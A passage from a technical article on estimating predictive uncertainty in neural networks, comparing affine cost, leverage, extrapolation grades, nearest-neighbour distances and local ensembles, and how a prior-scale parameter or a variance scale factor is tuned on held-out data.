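3. Substituting these into the constraint gives Pλ = φ(x), where P = ΦᵀΦ + MMᵀ/γ. The matrix MMᵀ is the identity with a zero in the constant's place.
4. The cost is therefore λᵀΦᵀΦλ + λᵀMMᵀλ/γ = λᵀPλ = φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x).

With γ = α, this equals the model variance divided by σ_e² in Fiedler and Lucia's version, where the bias has no prior. The matrix P has one row per feature plus one for the constant, regardless of the number of training examples, and we need to invert it only once.

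The result makes more sense if we use the weights ν_i to predict the function at x as Σ ν_i t_i, a weighted sum of the training targets. The noise in the targets adds σ_e²‖ν‖² to the variance of the error. The unknown last-layer weights multiply e, the part of the features that the ν_i do not reproduce, which adds σ_w²‖e‖². The bias cancels because the ν_i sum to one. The total variance is σ_e²(‖ν‖² + α‖e‖²), so minimising the affine cost finds the most accurate prediction of this kind, and the minimum gives the variance of its error.

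### Three training points

Suppose there are two features and three training examples, with features (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The convex hull is the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the affine hull is the whole horizontal axis. The affine cost at a point (a, b) is

a²/(2 + 1/α) + αb² + 1/3

| Features of the new input | Squared distance to the convex hull | Affine cost, α = 1 | Affine cost, α = 100 |
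|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.33 | 100.3 |

The last two points are equally far from the convex hull, but α affects their costs very differently. At (2, 0), the best weights for α = 100 are about −0.66, 0.33 and 1.33, with almost no residual, and the cost never exceeds 2.33 however large α becomes. At (0, 1), no combination of the training features comes closer than a distance of 1, so a residual always remains and the cost grows in proportion to α.

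The same split holds for any number of features. If d is the distance from φ(x) to the affine hull, the model variance is σ_w²d² plus a part that depends on the position along the hull. α hardly changes this second part along directions that the training features cover well. Tuning α therefore has little effect on the model variance for a yacht whose high speed moves its features further along a direction that the features of slower yachts already cover.

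Tiny variations in the training features can determine whether a point is off the hull. Moving the middle training point from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) makes the affine hull the whole plane, so no point is off it. The cost at (0, 1) then falls from 100 to 56 for α = 100 and from 10,000 to 138 for α = 10,000, and no value of α can raise it above 141. A real network usually has more training examples than features, and its features vary at least slightly in most directions, so the effect of α on a new input is a matter of degree.

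The affine cost can't exceed 1 at any point in the convex hull, because non-negative weights that sum to one have squares that sum to at most 1. A cost above 1 therefore proves that a point is outside. Fiedler and Lucia regard the region where the cost is below some level as a soft approximation of the convex hull, but when there are many examples this region can extend far beyond the hull. With 100 copies of each of the three training points, the cost at (2, 0) is 0.02, and it is still below 1 at (14, 0). That is the correct variance if the target really is linear in the features, but it is a poor measure of how far away a point is.

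The affine cost also does not detect gaps in the training data. If the only training features are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the cost is about 1 at each of them and 0.5 halfway between.

### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Statisticians had a version of the affine cost long before neural networks. The leverage of an input in linear regression is

h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x)

and ridge leverage adds a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, inside the bracket. With λ = 1/α, ridge leverage is the affine cost except for the treatment of the constant feature. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean of the data, in units of how much the data vary in that direction:

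D(x)² = (φ(x) − φ̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the mean of the training features and S is their covariance matrix. As Fadnavis (2026), in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, points out, leverage on centred features is D² divided by the number of training examples. In the three-point example, the training features have a variance of 2/3 along the axis, so D² at (2, 0) is 4 ÷ 2/3 = 6. Dividing by 3 gives 2, and the constant feature adds 1/3, which makes the 2.33 that the affine cost approaches as α grows. At (0, 1), neither leverage nor Mahalanobis distance has a value, because the training features have no variance in that direction and S has no inverse. The term 1/α makes the affine cost finite there.

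Fadnavis used leverage to set the widths of prediction intervals. The standard method, split conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on held-out data and gives every prediction an interval of the same width, wide enough to contain a chosen share of those errors. But in linear regression with constant noise, the variance of the error at a new input is σ_e²(1 + h(x)), where h(x) is the leverage, so a fixed width is too narrow where the leverage is high. Fadnavis made the width proportional to √(1 + h(x)). In simulations with constant noise, this cut the difference in coverage between low-leverage and high-leverage inputs from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1.

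The gains on real data were small. On a dataset of computer activity, the difference fell only from 18.9 points to 18.8, while adding a separate model of the noise brought it down to 7.5. Leverage measures only how well the data determine the function, so it can't help where the noise varies. The new inputs also came from the same source as the training data, so the experiments don't test leverage under extrapolation.

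Leverage also explains why training errors are a poor guide to uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, the variance of the error at a training point is σ_e²(1 − h), because the point pulls the fit towards itself. An isolated training point with a leverage near 1 has almost no training error, but a new observation there would have an error variance of nearly 2σ_e². Dividing each training error by 1 − h gives the error the model would have made if that point had been left out. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) applies this correction to whole networks, using the gradients with respect to all the weights as features. It proves that the exact ridge leverage of a training point is between 0 and 1. But large networks need an approximate matrix, which can give values above 1 and reverse the sign of the corrected error. The paper therefore caps the leverage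 at 0.9999.

### The extrapolation grade

Researchers who simulate atoms use a related measure to decide when to stop trusting a model. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation does. During a long simulation, the atoms can drift into arrangements unlike any in the training set.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, proposed a test for potentials that are linear in a fixed set of features. From the training data they choose an active set with as many arrangements as there are features, and put the features of these arrangements in the rows of a square matrix A. The weights that rebuild a new arrangement, and its extrapolation grade, are

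c = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹

grade(x) = max_k |c_k|

The affine cost is the sum of the squared rebuilding weights, while the grade is the largest absolute weight. Podryabinkin and Shapeev call a prediction interpolation if the grade is at most 1. This standard is looser than requiring the input to lie in the convex hull, because the weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

Replacing member k of the active set with the new arrangement would also multiply |det A| by |c_k|. When the grade exceeds a threshold, the program runs a quantum-mechanical calculation on the new arrangement, swaps it into the active set and refits the potential. The swaps keep the active set spread as widely as possible, a goal that statisticians call D-optimality.

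Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate this with an energy curve of one variable between −4 and 4, and a potential θ₁x² + θ₂x³. The active set is the two most widely spread training points, −4 and 4, which gives a grade of 0.19 at x = 2, 1 at x = 4, 1.76 at x = 5 and 6 at x = 8. A potential fitted to the values of x that a simulation would usually visit had a smaller average error than one fitted to −4 and 4 (0.25 against 0.46), but its energy curve wrongly turned downwards beyond about x = −3, so a simulation could escape there. The potential fitted to −4 and 4 did not have this defect.

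They then simulated 128 lithium atoms. For 95% of the arrangements, the typical force error was between 0.04 and 0.22 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) times the grade. The grade therefore predicts the order of magnitude of the error, with a range of more than a factor of five. The threshold controls the trade-off between cost and accuracy:

| Threshold | Quantum-mechanical calculations | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
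|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

They recommend a threshold between 2 and 11, although the largest error more than doubled at 11.

Their test with melting lithium is real extrapolation. A potential trained on crystals at 300 K had a force error of 0.016 eV/Å at that temperature and 12.1 eV/Å on the liquid at 900 K. When they raised a simulation from 450 K to 900 K and used the grade to choose new calculations, most of those calculations came in the 100 femtoseconds after the crystal melted. At the melting temperature, simulations with a fixed potential failed about every 15 picoseconds. Using the grade to choose about 50 extra calculations, they simulated half a microsecond without a failure.

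Researchers still use the grade with similar thresholds. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) counts any grade above 1 as extrapolation but uses a separate, adjustable threshold for choosing new training data. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) selects arrangements with a grade of at least 2.1 and stops the calculation if the grade exceeds 10.

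A few extreme training examples can make the grade so low that it understates extrapolation. In the one-variable example, an active set of −8 and 8 would lower the grade at x = 5 from 1.76 to 0.32. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a software package that reduces this problem by discarding atoms with unusually large forces before it builds the active set, and presents this as a clear advantage over the original procedure.

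### A grade for neural networks

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, developed a grade for neural networks that cover much of the periodic table. They sort the training atoms of each chemical element into clusters by their features. The grade of a new atom is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster, divided by a threshold for that cluster. The threshold is the median distance of the cluster's training atoms plus three standard deviations, estimated by a method that outliers barely affect. About 2–5% of the training atoms have a grade above 1. Using several clusters reduces the problem with gaps because a point midway between two clusters is far from both.

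They compared this grade with the active-set grade and with the disagreement among three separately trained networks. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the force error on an atom, first for held-out data from the training collection, OMat24, and then for a different collection, SMAX. They tried two kinds of feature, the network's last hidden layer and a compressed version of the much larger set of quantities from which the network computes that layer.

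| Measure | Features | OMat24 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster grade | Larger set, compressed | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Active-set grade, one set per cluster | Larger set, compressed | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Cluster grade | Last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Active-set grade | Last hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Disagreement of three networks | None | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Disagreement among the three networks was clearly the best predictor of error, but it requires three times as much computation. The cluster grade increased the computation for a simulation by anywhere from less than 1% to about 6%. The choice of features mattered more than the choice between the two grades.

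The grade was better at separating familiar atoms from unfamiliar ones than at ranking errors among the familiar ones. A full-size network trained only on OMat24 flagged 28.9% of the atoms in SMAX. Its average force error was 0.12 eV/Å on the unflagged atoms and 8.4 eV/Å on the flagged ones, though a few extreme arrangements account for much of the error on the flagged atoms. After training on both collections, the network flagged 3.0% of the SMAX atoms.

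### Nearest neighbours

A simpler measure is the average distance to the k nearest training examples in feature space:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖φ(x) − φ_i‖, summed over the k nearest examples

*Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) uses this formula with last-layer features averaged over all atoms in a structure. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) defines one version in input space and another in the last hidden layer.

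The nearest-neighbour distance detects gaps between training points. With training features at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) only, the point halfway between them is at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour, the same as (2, 0). Bonnasse-Gahot found that, in image classifiers, distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than hull membership did. But the measure treats all directions alike. With the same two training features, (2, 0) and (1, 1) are both at a distance of 1, although the training data give some information about the function's slope along the first axis and none along the second.

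*Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of predicted energies and found that a distance in feature space was the best calibrated. This required fitting a conversion from distance to error, because distance has no natural relation to error size. *LTAU-FF* (2024) makes the same point about all distance measures and predicts that they will fail for inputs so far from every training point that the errors at the nearest ones are no longer a guide. The affine cost does give a variance once σ_e² and α are known, but the training data do little to determine the right α outside the hull.

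### Do equally good models disagree?

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2020) instead defines a model as extrapolating at an input if many different predictions there would be equally consistent with the training data. An ordinary ensemble tests for this by training many networks. Local ensembles use one trained network, adjust its weights slightly in ways that leave the training loss almost unchanged, and measure how much its prediction at that input changes.

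The method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. If u_j and λ_j are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about

½ Σ_j λ_j (u_jᵀδ)²

The weights can move along directions with λ_j near zero, called flat directions, without harming the fit. Let the columns of U be the flat directions, and let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. A random change δ along the flat directions, with variance ε in each, changes the prediction by about g(x)ᵀδ, which has a standard deviation of √ε ‖Uᵀg(x)‖. The extrapolation score is ‖Uᵀg(x)‖.

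For linear regression, g(x) is φ(x), and the flat directions are those orthogonal to every training feature vector. In the three-point example, the scores at (0.5, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, 0 and 1. The score therefore matches the part of the affine cost that α controls and does not measure distance along the hull. Madras and colleagues prefer it to the Laplace approximation, whose variance divides each term by λ_j and so becomes unstable when λ_j is close to zero. A prior on the weights also prevents this by adding a constant to every λ_j, but the variance then depends on the prior.

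In practice the program finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues and treats all the others as flat. The user decides how many to find, which Madras and colleagues say is ultimately a judgement call. Memory is the main limit, because each direction contains one number for every weight in the network.

To check the approximation, they trained 20 networks on each of four regression datasets and compared the score with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for the noisier diabetes data.

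Another experiment on the same datasets created blind spots by adding new inputs, each of which was a combination of two existing inputs during training, so the network could not learn their separate effects. At test time, a new input's value was sometimes drawn independently of the other two, which broke the relationship but kept the value within its usual range. Local ensembles detected the broken relationships better than nearest-neighbour distance did, whether that distance was measured on the inputs, the last hidden layer or all the hidden layers together.

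Results on photographs of celebrities were mixed. Madras and colleagues trained image classifiers on sets in which two attributes always appeared together, such as being male and wearing glasses, then tested them on images that broke the pattern. The classifiers got at least 90% of those images wrong. The version of the score that uses the gradient of the prediction separated the pattern-breaking images from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A version that uses the gradient of the loss reached 0.77 on one pair of attributes but only about 0.45 on two others. One possible reason is that small changes to the weights leave the network relying on the same misleading attribute, so all the nearby networks make the same mistake. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained networks can differ in ways that a local ensemble does not capture.

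### Changes that the features discard

If two inputs have the same features, every measure that uses only those features gives them the same value. In the calm-water example, a yacht in waves can therefore have the same affine cost, leverage, Mahalanobis distance, grade and nearest-neighbour distance as one in calm water. Local ensembles can avoid this failure because they use gradients with respect to all the weights, including those on wave height.

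A network's last hidden layer can lose information about the input. The networks of Lysogorskiy and colleagues compute all 65 features of this layer from only 17 numbers. Describing the positions of an atom's N neighbours, ignoring rotations, takes 3N − 3 numbers, which is 18 for seven neighbours. Different surroundings can therefore produce identical features, which is probably why the grades based on the last hidden layer did worst.

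Their larger set has 7,194 quantities, which they compressed to 128 with a fixed random projection that roughly preserves distances. This improved the correlation with force errors, but for all six elements they tried, the first version failed when they pulled the atoms of a crystal apart. As the neighbours moved out of range, all the quantities shrank towards zero, a value well inside the range of the training data, so the grade did not flag the stretched crystal as far from that data. They fixed this by scaling each atom's vector of quantities to the same length and adding the logarithm of the original length as a separate feature, which slightly lowered the correlation with the errors.

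Measuring distance between the raw inputs avoids losing information in the network, but it also counts changes that don't matter, such as a yacht's paint colour. It still can't reflect differences in anything the inputs leave out. In Podryabinkin and Shapeev's lithium potential, the energy of each atom depends only on its neighbours within 5 Å, so a change further away doesn't affect that atom's predicted energy or its features.

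## How is a single scale parameter tuned on held-out data?

The affine cost needs a value for α to turn distance from the training data into a variance, but the training targets provide little information about the right value away from the training features. Fiedler and Lucia therefore set α with extra labelled data. Many other researchers leave the model's settings unchanged and multiply its whole predictive variance by one number. Both methods fit a single number, but they change the variance in different places.

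### The procedure

Fiedler and Lucia begin by maximising the marginal likelihood over all the network's weights, the noise variance σ_e² and α. They then keep everything except α and choose the α that gives the highest LPD on held-out data. The predictive variance is

σ_e² (1 + c(x, α))

where c is the affine cost, which equals the model variance divided by σ_e². Since σ_w² = ασ_e² and σ_e² does not change, raising α raises the weight prior variance in proportion. Tuning α is therefore a way of revising, after training, how large the final-layer weights might have been.

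Searching over α takes little computation. After one eigendecomposition of ΦᵀΦ (with centred features), each new α changes only the 1/α term in the denominators μ_j + 1/α, where μ_j are the eigenvalues, so trying it doesn't require another matrix inversion.

The predicted mean also stays the same, because Fiedler and Lucia define it as the output of the trained network, whose final-layer weights are already set. In a strict Bayesian treatment, changing α would change the mean, because the posterior mean of the weight along direction u_j is the least-squares weight multiplied by μ_j/(μ_j + 1/α). The change is tiny where the training features cover a direction well. With μ_j = 50, raising α from 25 to 2,500 moves the multiplier from 0.9992 to 0.99999. With μ_j = 0.02, the multiplier moves from 0.33 to 0.98, which nearly triples a weight that the data barely determine (with σ_e = 0.1, the least-squares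 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71). Keeping the mean fixed avoids this jump, but the mean and the variance then no longer come from the same prior.

### Which held-out points can fix α?

Take the earlier example with training features (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and let σ_e be 0.1. The predictive variance at (a, b) is

0.01 × [4/3 + a²/(2 + 1/α) + αb²]

Suppose the network's error is 0.12 at a held-out point with features (0.5, 0), and 0.5 at two others, (2, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the log predictive density at each point.

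| α | (0.5, 0), error 0.12 | (2, 0), error 0.5 | (0, 1), error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | −3.79 | −4.40 |
| 23.7 | 0.701 | −3.01 | −0.73 |
| 100 | 0.701 | −2.98 | −1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.701 | −2.97 | −2.08 |

The point at (0.5, 0) lies inside the convex hull, and its score is the same to three decimal places for every α in the table, so even many such points would not help choose between α = 1 and α = 1,000.

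At (0, 1), the score peaks at α ≈ 23.7, where the predictive variance equals the squared error, 0.25. The model is overconfident at smaller α and needlessly uncertain at larger α.

The point at (2, 0) is also an extrapolation, but it lies on the affine hull. Its score improves slightly as α grows and then levels off. The standard deviation there cannot exceed 0.18 for any α, so the error of 0.5 is always surprisingly large. If this were the only held-out point, the search would choose the largest α allowed, which would barely improve the score at (2, 0) but make the error bars at (0, 1) very large. Tuning α therefore requires held-out points off the affine hull.

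A few of them are enough to decide it. If 99 held-out points lie at (0.5, 0) and one at (0, 1), the best α is still about 23.7, because the other 99 have no preference. When several points are well off the hull, the best value is approximately

α ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ²/(σ_e² dᵢ²)

where rᵢ is the error at point i and dᵢ is its distance from the affine hull. For the single point at (0, 1) this gives 25, close to the exact value. The formula measures how fast errors grow with distance from the hull.

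Many held-out points can provide little evidence about the scale. If the target is linear in the features, the errors at all points along the second axis come from the same unknown weight. Ten held-out points there measure that weight ten times but provide no information about the weights along other unused directions. The modeller could instead train on these points, which would determine the weight directly and remove most of the error. Holding them out makes sense only if that weight is representative of the weights that neither the training data nor the held-out data can determine.

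The LPD can also have more than one peak. Suppose the held-out points are (0, 0.1), with an error of 0.5, and (0, 1), with an error of 0.1. The average LPD is −3.64 when α is near zero, falls to −3.72 at α ≈ 6 and then rises to −1.50 at α ≈ 1,000. A search that starts at a small α and only accepts increases in LPD would stop near zero. Trying a grid of values from very small to very large avoids this, but even the higher peak fits poorly, as it gives a standard deviation of more than 3 to a prediction that is off by 0.1. No single scale suits both points, because the error does not grow with distance from the hull as the model assumes.

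### The simulation

Fiedler and Lucia tested the procedure on a simulated function with one input and two outputs, with noise standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. Their network had hidden layers of 20 tanh units. They compared three models: a last-layer network trained by marginal likelihood, Bayesian linear regression on the features of a network trained on squared error, and a network with a distribution over every weight, trained by mean-field variational inference.

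| Model | Training LPD | Test LPD |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer network, α from marginal likelihood | 0.42 | −18.14 |
| Last-layer network, α tuned on held-out data | 0.41 | −1.83 |
| Regression on ready-made features, α from marginal likelihood | 0.29 | −19.20 |
| Regression on ready-made features, α tuned on held-out data | 0.29 | −1.95 |
| Variational network | 0.00 | −2.30 |

Tuning improved the test score by more than 16 for both last-layer models. Since the predicted means did not change, the whole gain came from wider error bars. The training score worsened by 0.01 or less. Training the features by marginal likelihood gave an advantage of only 0.12 after tuning.

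The variational network beat both last-layer models before they were tuned and lost to both afterwards. In the journal version, Fiedler and Lucia note that its variance did not grow much outside the training data. The comparison is uneven because only the last-layer models were tuned on extra labelled data. Fiedler and Lucia point out that the variational network has no α to adjust, but they could have multiplied its predictive variance by a factor fitted to the same data.

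Neither version of the paper states where the validation and test inputs lie. The validation set almost certainly included inputs whose features left the affine hull, because otherwise its LPD would hardly have depended on α. If those inputs came from the same regions as the test inputs, the score of −1.83 is a best case for extrapolation, since α was tuned on the same kind of errors it was tested on. The result is still useful, because it was not obvious that one number would be enough to fit those errors.

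The simulation also used the same α for both outputs but a separate noise variance for each. Fiedler and Lucia defend this by interpreting α as a penalty for extrapolation, which happens in the feature space that all the outputs share. But σ_w² = ασ_e², so a noisier output automatically gets wider error bars both near the data and away from it. The fitted noise levels were 0.051 and 0.17, which makes the second output's standard deviation 3.3 times the first's at every input, whatever α is. Sensor noise does not indicate how much a function varies in an unexplored region. If both outputs were off by 0.5 at (0, 1) in the three-point example, the best shared α would give them standard deviations of about 0.37 and 1.23. Tuning a separate α for each output after training would avoid the problem and needs only one more search per output.

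α also can't correct the noise variance. The fitted 0.17 is 15% below the true value of 0.2, so the second output's error bars are somewhat too narrow near the training data, where α has almost no effect.

### Scaling the whole variance

The alternative is to multiply every predictive variance by the same factor s², chosen to maximise the LPD on held-out data. If the errors are rᵢ and the predicted variances are σᵢ², the part of the average LPD that depends on s is

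−log s − (1/(2s²)) × (1/n) Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s² = (1/n) Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²

The best factor is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, so no search is necessary. A factor of 1 means the variances were right on average, and a factor of 4 means the error bars should be twice as wide.

In the three-point example with α = 1, the ratio is 1.02 at (0.5, 0) and 10.7 at (0, 1). The table shows both points after each kind of tuning.

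| Tuning | LPD at (0.5, 0) | LPD at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | −4.40 |
| s² = 1.02, fitted at (0.5, 0) | 0.70 | −4.32 |
| s² = 10.7, fitted at (0, 1) | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| s² = 5.87, fitted at both | 0.24 | −0.84 |
| α = 23.7, fitted at both | 0.70 | −0.73 |

If the scale factor is fitted at (0.5, 0), the variance at (0, 1) stays about as wrong as before. If it is fitted at (0, 1), it corrects the variance there but widens every other interval too. For example, the 95% interval at (0.5, 0), which was already about right, grows from ±0.23 to ±0.76.

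At α = 1, the variance at (0, 1) is 1.6 times the variance at (0.5, 0), while the squared error is 17 times as large. Multiplying both variances by s² cannot change their ratio, but raising α to 23.7 increases it to 17.

The factor also depends on the mix of held-out points. With 99 points at (0.5, 0) and one at (0, 1), s² is 1.11, so the single extrapolation point has almost no influence. Fitting α to the same data would give 23.7.

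Fitting s² corrects errors near the data, which α cannot. For Fiedler and Lucia's second output, where the noise is underestimated, s² would be about 1.4. A modeller could use both, fitting s² to ordinary held-out points and α to points outside the hull. Multiplying σ_e² and σ_w² by the same s² leaves α unchanged, so the two adjustments do not interfere much.

### Where the factor comes from and who uses it

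Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed multiplying the predicted standard deviation by a constant. The method is analogous to temperature scaling, a standard correction for classifiers that divides the network's output scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Levi and colleagues chose a single constant partly because it is less likely to overfit the held-out data, and found that it worked about as well as a much more complicated method. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) credits two groups with introducing the idea independently.

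Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, explain why networks need the correction even on familiar data. A network that predicts its own noise variance learns to match its squared errors on the training set. Those errors are smaller than those on new data because it has partly memorised the training targets, so the predicted variance is too small.

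They tested the factor on four medical tasks, such as estimating a child's age from a hand scan and locating a surgical instrument in a video frame, with three network designs for each. The fitted factor, which multiplies the standard deviation, ranged from 1.26 to 3.98 across the twelve cases. Before scaling, one network's 90% intervals for age contained about half of the true values. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in every case, but some intervals at lower confidence levels became too wide.

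Laves and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a more flexible correction. It did about as well as the single factor on the larger datasets but tended to overfit on the smallest, which had 600 images for calibration. A single factor is harder to overfit, although it slightly raised the calibration error of one network that was already well calibrated, from 0.11 to 0.15.

Researchers who simulate atoms use the same factor. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, review its use with ensembles, where σᵢ² is the spread of the networks' predictions. With a small ensemble of M networks, the simple average of rᵢ²/σᵢ² is too large. A few networks will sometimes agree by chance, and the tiny variances that result make some of the ratios huge. They give a corrected formula:

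s² = −1/M + ((M − 3)/(M − 1)) × (1/n) Σ rᵢ²/σᵢ²

With five networks and an average ratio of 4, the corrected factor is 1.8, less than half the uncorrected factor. The formula requires at least four networks. Grasselli and colleagues warn that it may be hard to separate the noise variance from the model variance after scaling, because one cannot tell from the factor which of them was wrong.

To check whether one factor is enough, they suggest grouping the held-out points by predicted variance and plotting each group's mean squared error against its mean predicted variance, with both axes logarithmic. Changing s² shifts the whole plot sideways without changing its shape. If the points do not lie along a straight line, no single factor will calibrate the model, and it may need a factor that varies with the input.

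The method is still in use. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026) trains a network to estimate several quantities from a single transit, the dip in a star's light as a planet passes in front of it. It then fixes the network's weights, fits one scale per quantity on the validation set, and checks the coverage of the 68% and 95% intervals. A separate scale for each output avoids the difficulty with Fiedler and Lucia's shared α.

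### Does α matter in large networks?

Grasselli and colleagues write the model variance of a last layer as a factor times φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + ς²I)⁻¹φ(x), where ς² plays the role of 1/α. In their numerical experiments, calibrating the factor was crucial, but changing ς² by several orders of magnitude hardly affected the variance. This seems to conflict with Fiedler and Lucia's results.

Both findings follow from the same formula, in which α matters only along directions that the training features barely cover. A large training set usually gives every direction some coverage. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, lowering α from a million to a thousand reduces the largest possible term by only 9%. But in Fiedler and Lucia's three-sample example, one direction had no coverage.

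Whether raising α has much effect therefore depends on whether the network has directions with little or no coverage, which a modeller can check by computing the eigenvalues. If all of them are much larger than 1/α, raising α will do almost nothing, and the only adjustment left is to multiply the variance by a factor. This widens the error bars everywhere, not just far from the data.

### The cost of a large prior variance

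Since too small an α causes such large penalties, a modeller might simply make it very large. The LPD puts a price on this. If the predictive variance is k times the squared error, the score falls below its best value by

½ (log k + 1/k − 1)

A variance ten times too large lowers the LPD by 0.70, and one ten times too small lowers it by 3.35. When the right α is uncertain, a high guess is therefore safer than a low one by this measure. A high guess may not suit other uses, because a controller that widens its safety margins with the variance could become too cautious to act.

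In regression, a large α does little harm near the training data. Even if α is infinite, the model variance averaged over the training inputs cannot exceed σ_e² × (K + 1)/m, where K is the number of features and m the number of training examples. For 20 features and 200 examples, that widens the average error bar by at most about 5%. This is why the training LPD in Fiedler and Lucia's simulation barely moved. The variance can be larger at new inputs from the same source. If the features are normally distributed, the average model variance at these inputs for infinite α is roughly σ_e² × K/(m − K − 1), which is 0.11σ_e² with 200 examples but 2.2σ_e² with only 30. A large α therefore does little harm at new inputs only when the training examples far outnumber the features.

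A large scale parameter can do much more harm in classifiers. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies the Laplace approximation in classifiers. The weight penalty used in training already implies a prior variance, but practitioners often choose a new one afterwards, as Fiedler and Lucia do with α. For a ReLU network with two classes, the paper proves that raising the prior variance lowers the model's confidence at every input. As the prior variance goes to zero, the confidence returns to that of the original network. A very large prior variance therefore reduces overconfidence far from the data but also makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs.

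They reject the usual solution, choosing the prior variance by validation likelihood, because it considers only points close to the training data. They add unlabelled noise images to the validation set and minimise

(average cross-entropy on the validation images) − λ × (average entropy on the noise images)

Cross-entropy is the negative log probability the model gives the correct class. Entropy is highest when the model gives all classes the same probability, so the second term rewards uncertainty about noise. They set λ to 0.25.

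For each of four image collections, they trained a network to separate two easily confused classes. They then tested it on ordinary images and on random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100, far outside the range of any image. The table shows the average confidence in per cent, where 50 means complete uncertainty. The last-layer column gives results for the Laplace approximation applied only to the final layer.

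| Collection | Original, ordinary | Original, noise | Temperature scaling, ordinary | Temperature scaling, noise | Last layer, ordinary | Last layer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 90.5 | 97.6 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 53.5 |

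Temperature scaling fails on noise for the same reason that s² fails at (0, 1). Temperature scaling applies one correction everywhere, and ordinary held-out images determine its size. The last-layer method brings confidence on noise close to 50% for three of the four collections and to 67.5% for MNIST, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary images by 19 to 28 points.

Some of that fall in confidence corrects overconfidence. Temperature scaling brings a classifier's average confidence roughly into line with its accuracy on ordinary images, so the temperature-scaled confidences are a rough guide to how confident the networks should have been. By that standard, the last-layer method was underconfident by 8 to 21 points. The method did not change the predicted classes, so accuracy stayed the same.

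The loss of confidence is probably larger in classification than in regression because examples predicted with high confidence constrain the weights very little. In regression, every training example contributes to ΦᵀΦ at full weight. In a two-class Laplace approximation, each example's contribution is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This multiplier is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.001 for a prediction of 99.9%. If a network predicts nearly all its training examples with high confidence, the prior therefore sets much of the variance, even close to those examples.

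The results with all ten classes were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered the confidence on ordinary images from 97.1% to 92.8% and on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 98.7% to 17.4%, where 10% would be complete uncertainty. On MNIST, it hardly affected the confidence on ordinary images (99.2% to 98.4%) and left the confidence on the noise at 99.9%.

Noise images can't be used to tune α for a regression model as they can for a classifier. A classifier should give all classes equal probability when an input carries no information about its class, so a noise image needs no label. Regression has no such natural limit, so a variance of 1, 100 or 10,000 could be right for an input far from the data, and only a measured target there can distinguish between them.

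## Does a variance tuned on held-out data hold up in new regions?

Tuning α or scaling the whole variance makes the predictive variance match the errors in the region that supplied the held-out data. This match holds in another region only if the ratio of squared error to predicted variance is about the same there. In tests from 2026, the ratio often stayed roughly the same when the new inputs resembled the training inputs, but often changed a great deal for inputs beyond those. These tests chose a model's settings on held-out data or rescaled its variance, but did not tune α, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

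### Seven datasets and three levels of shift

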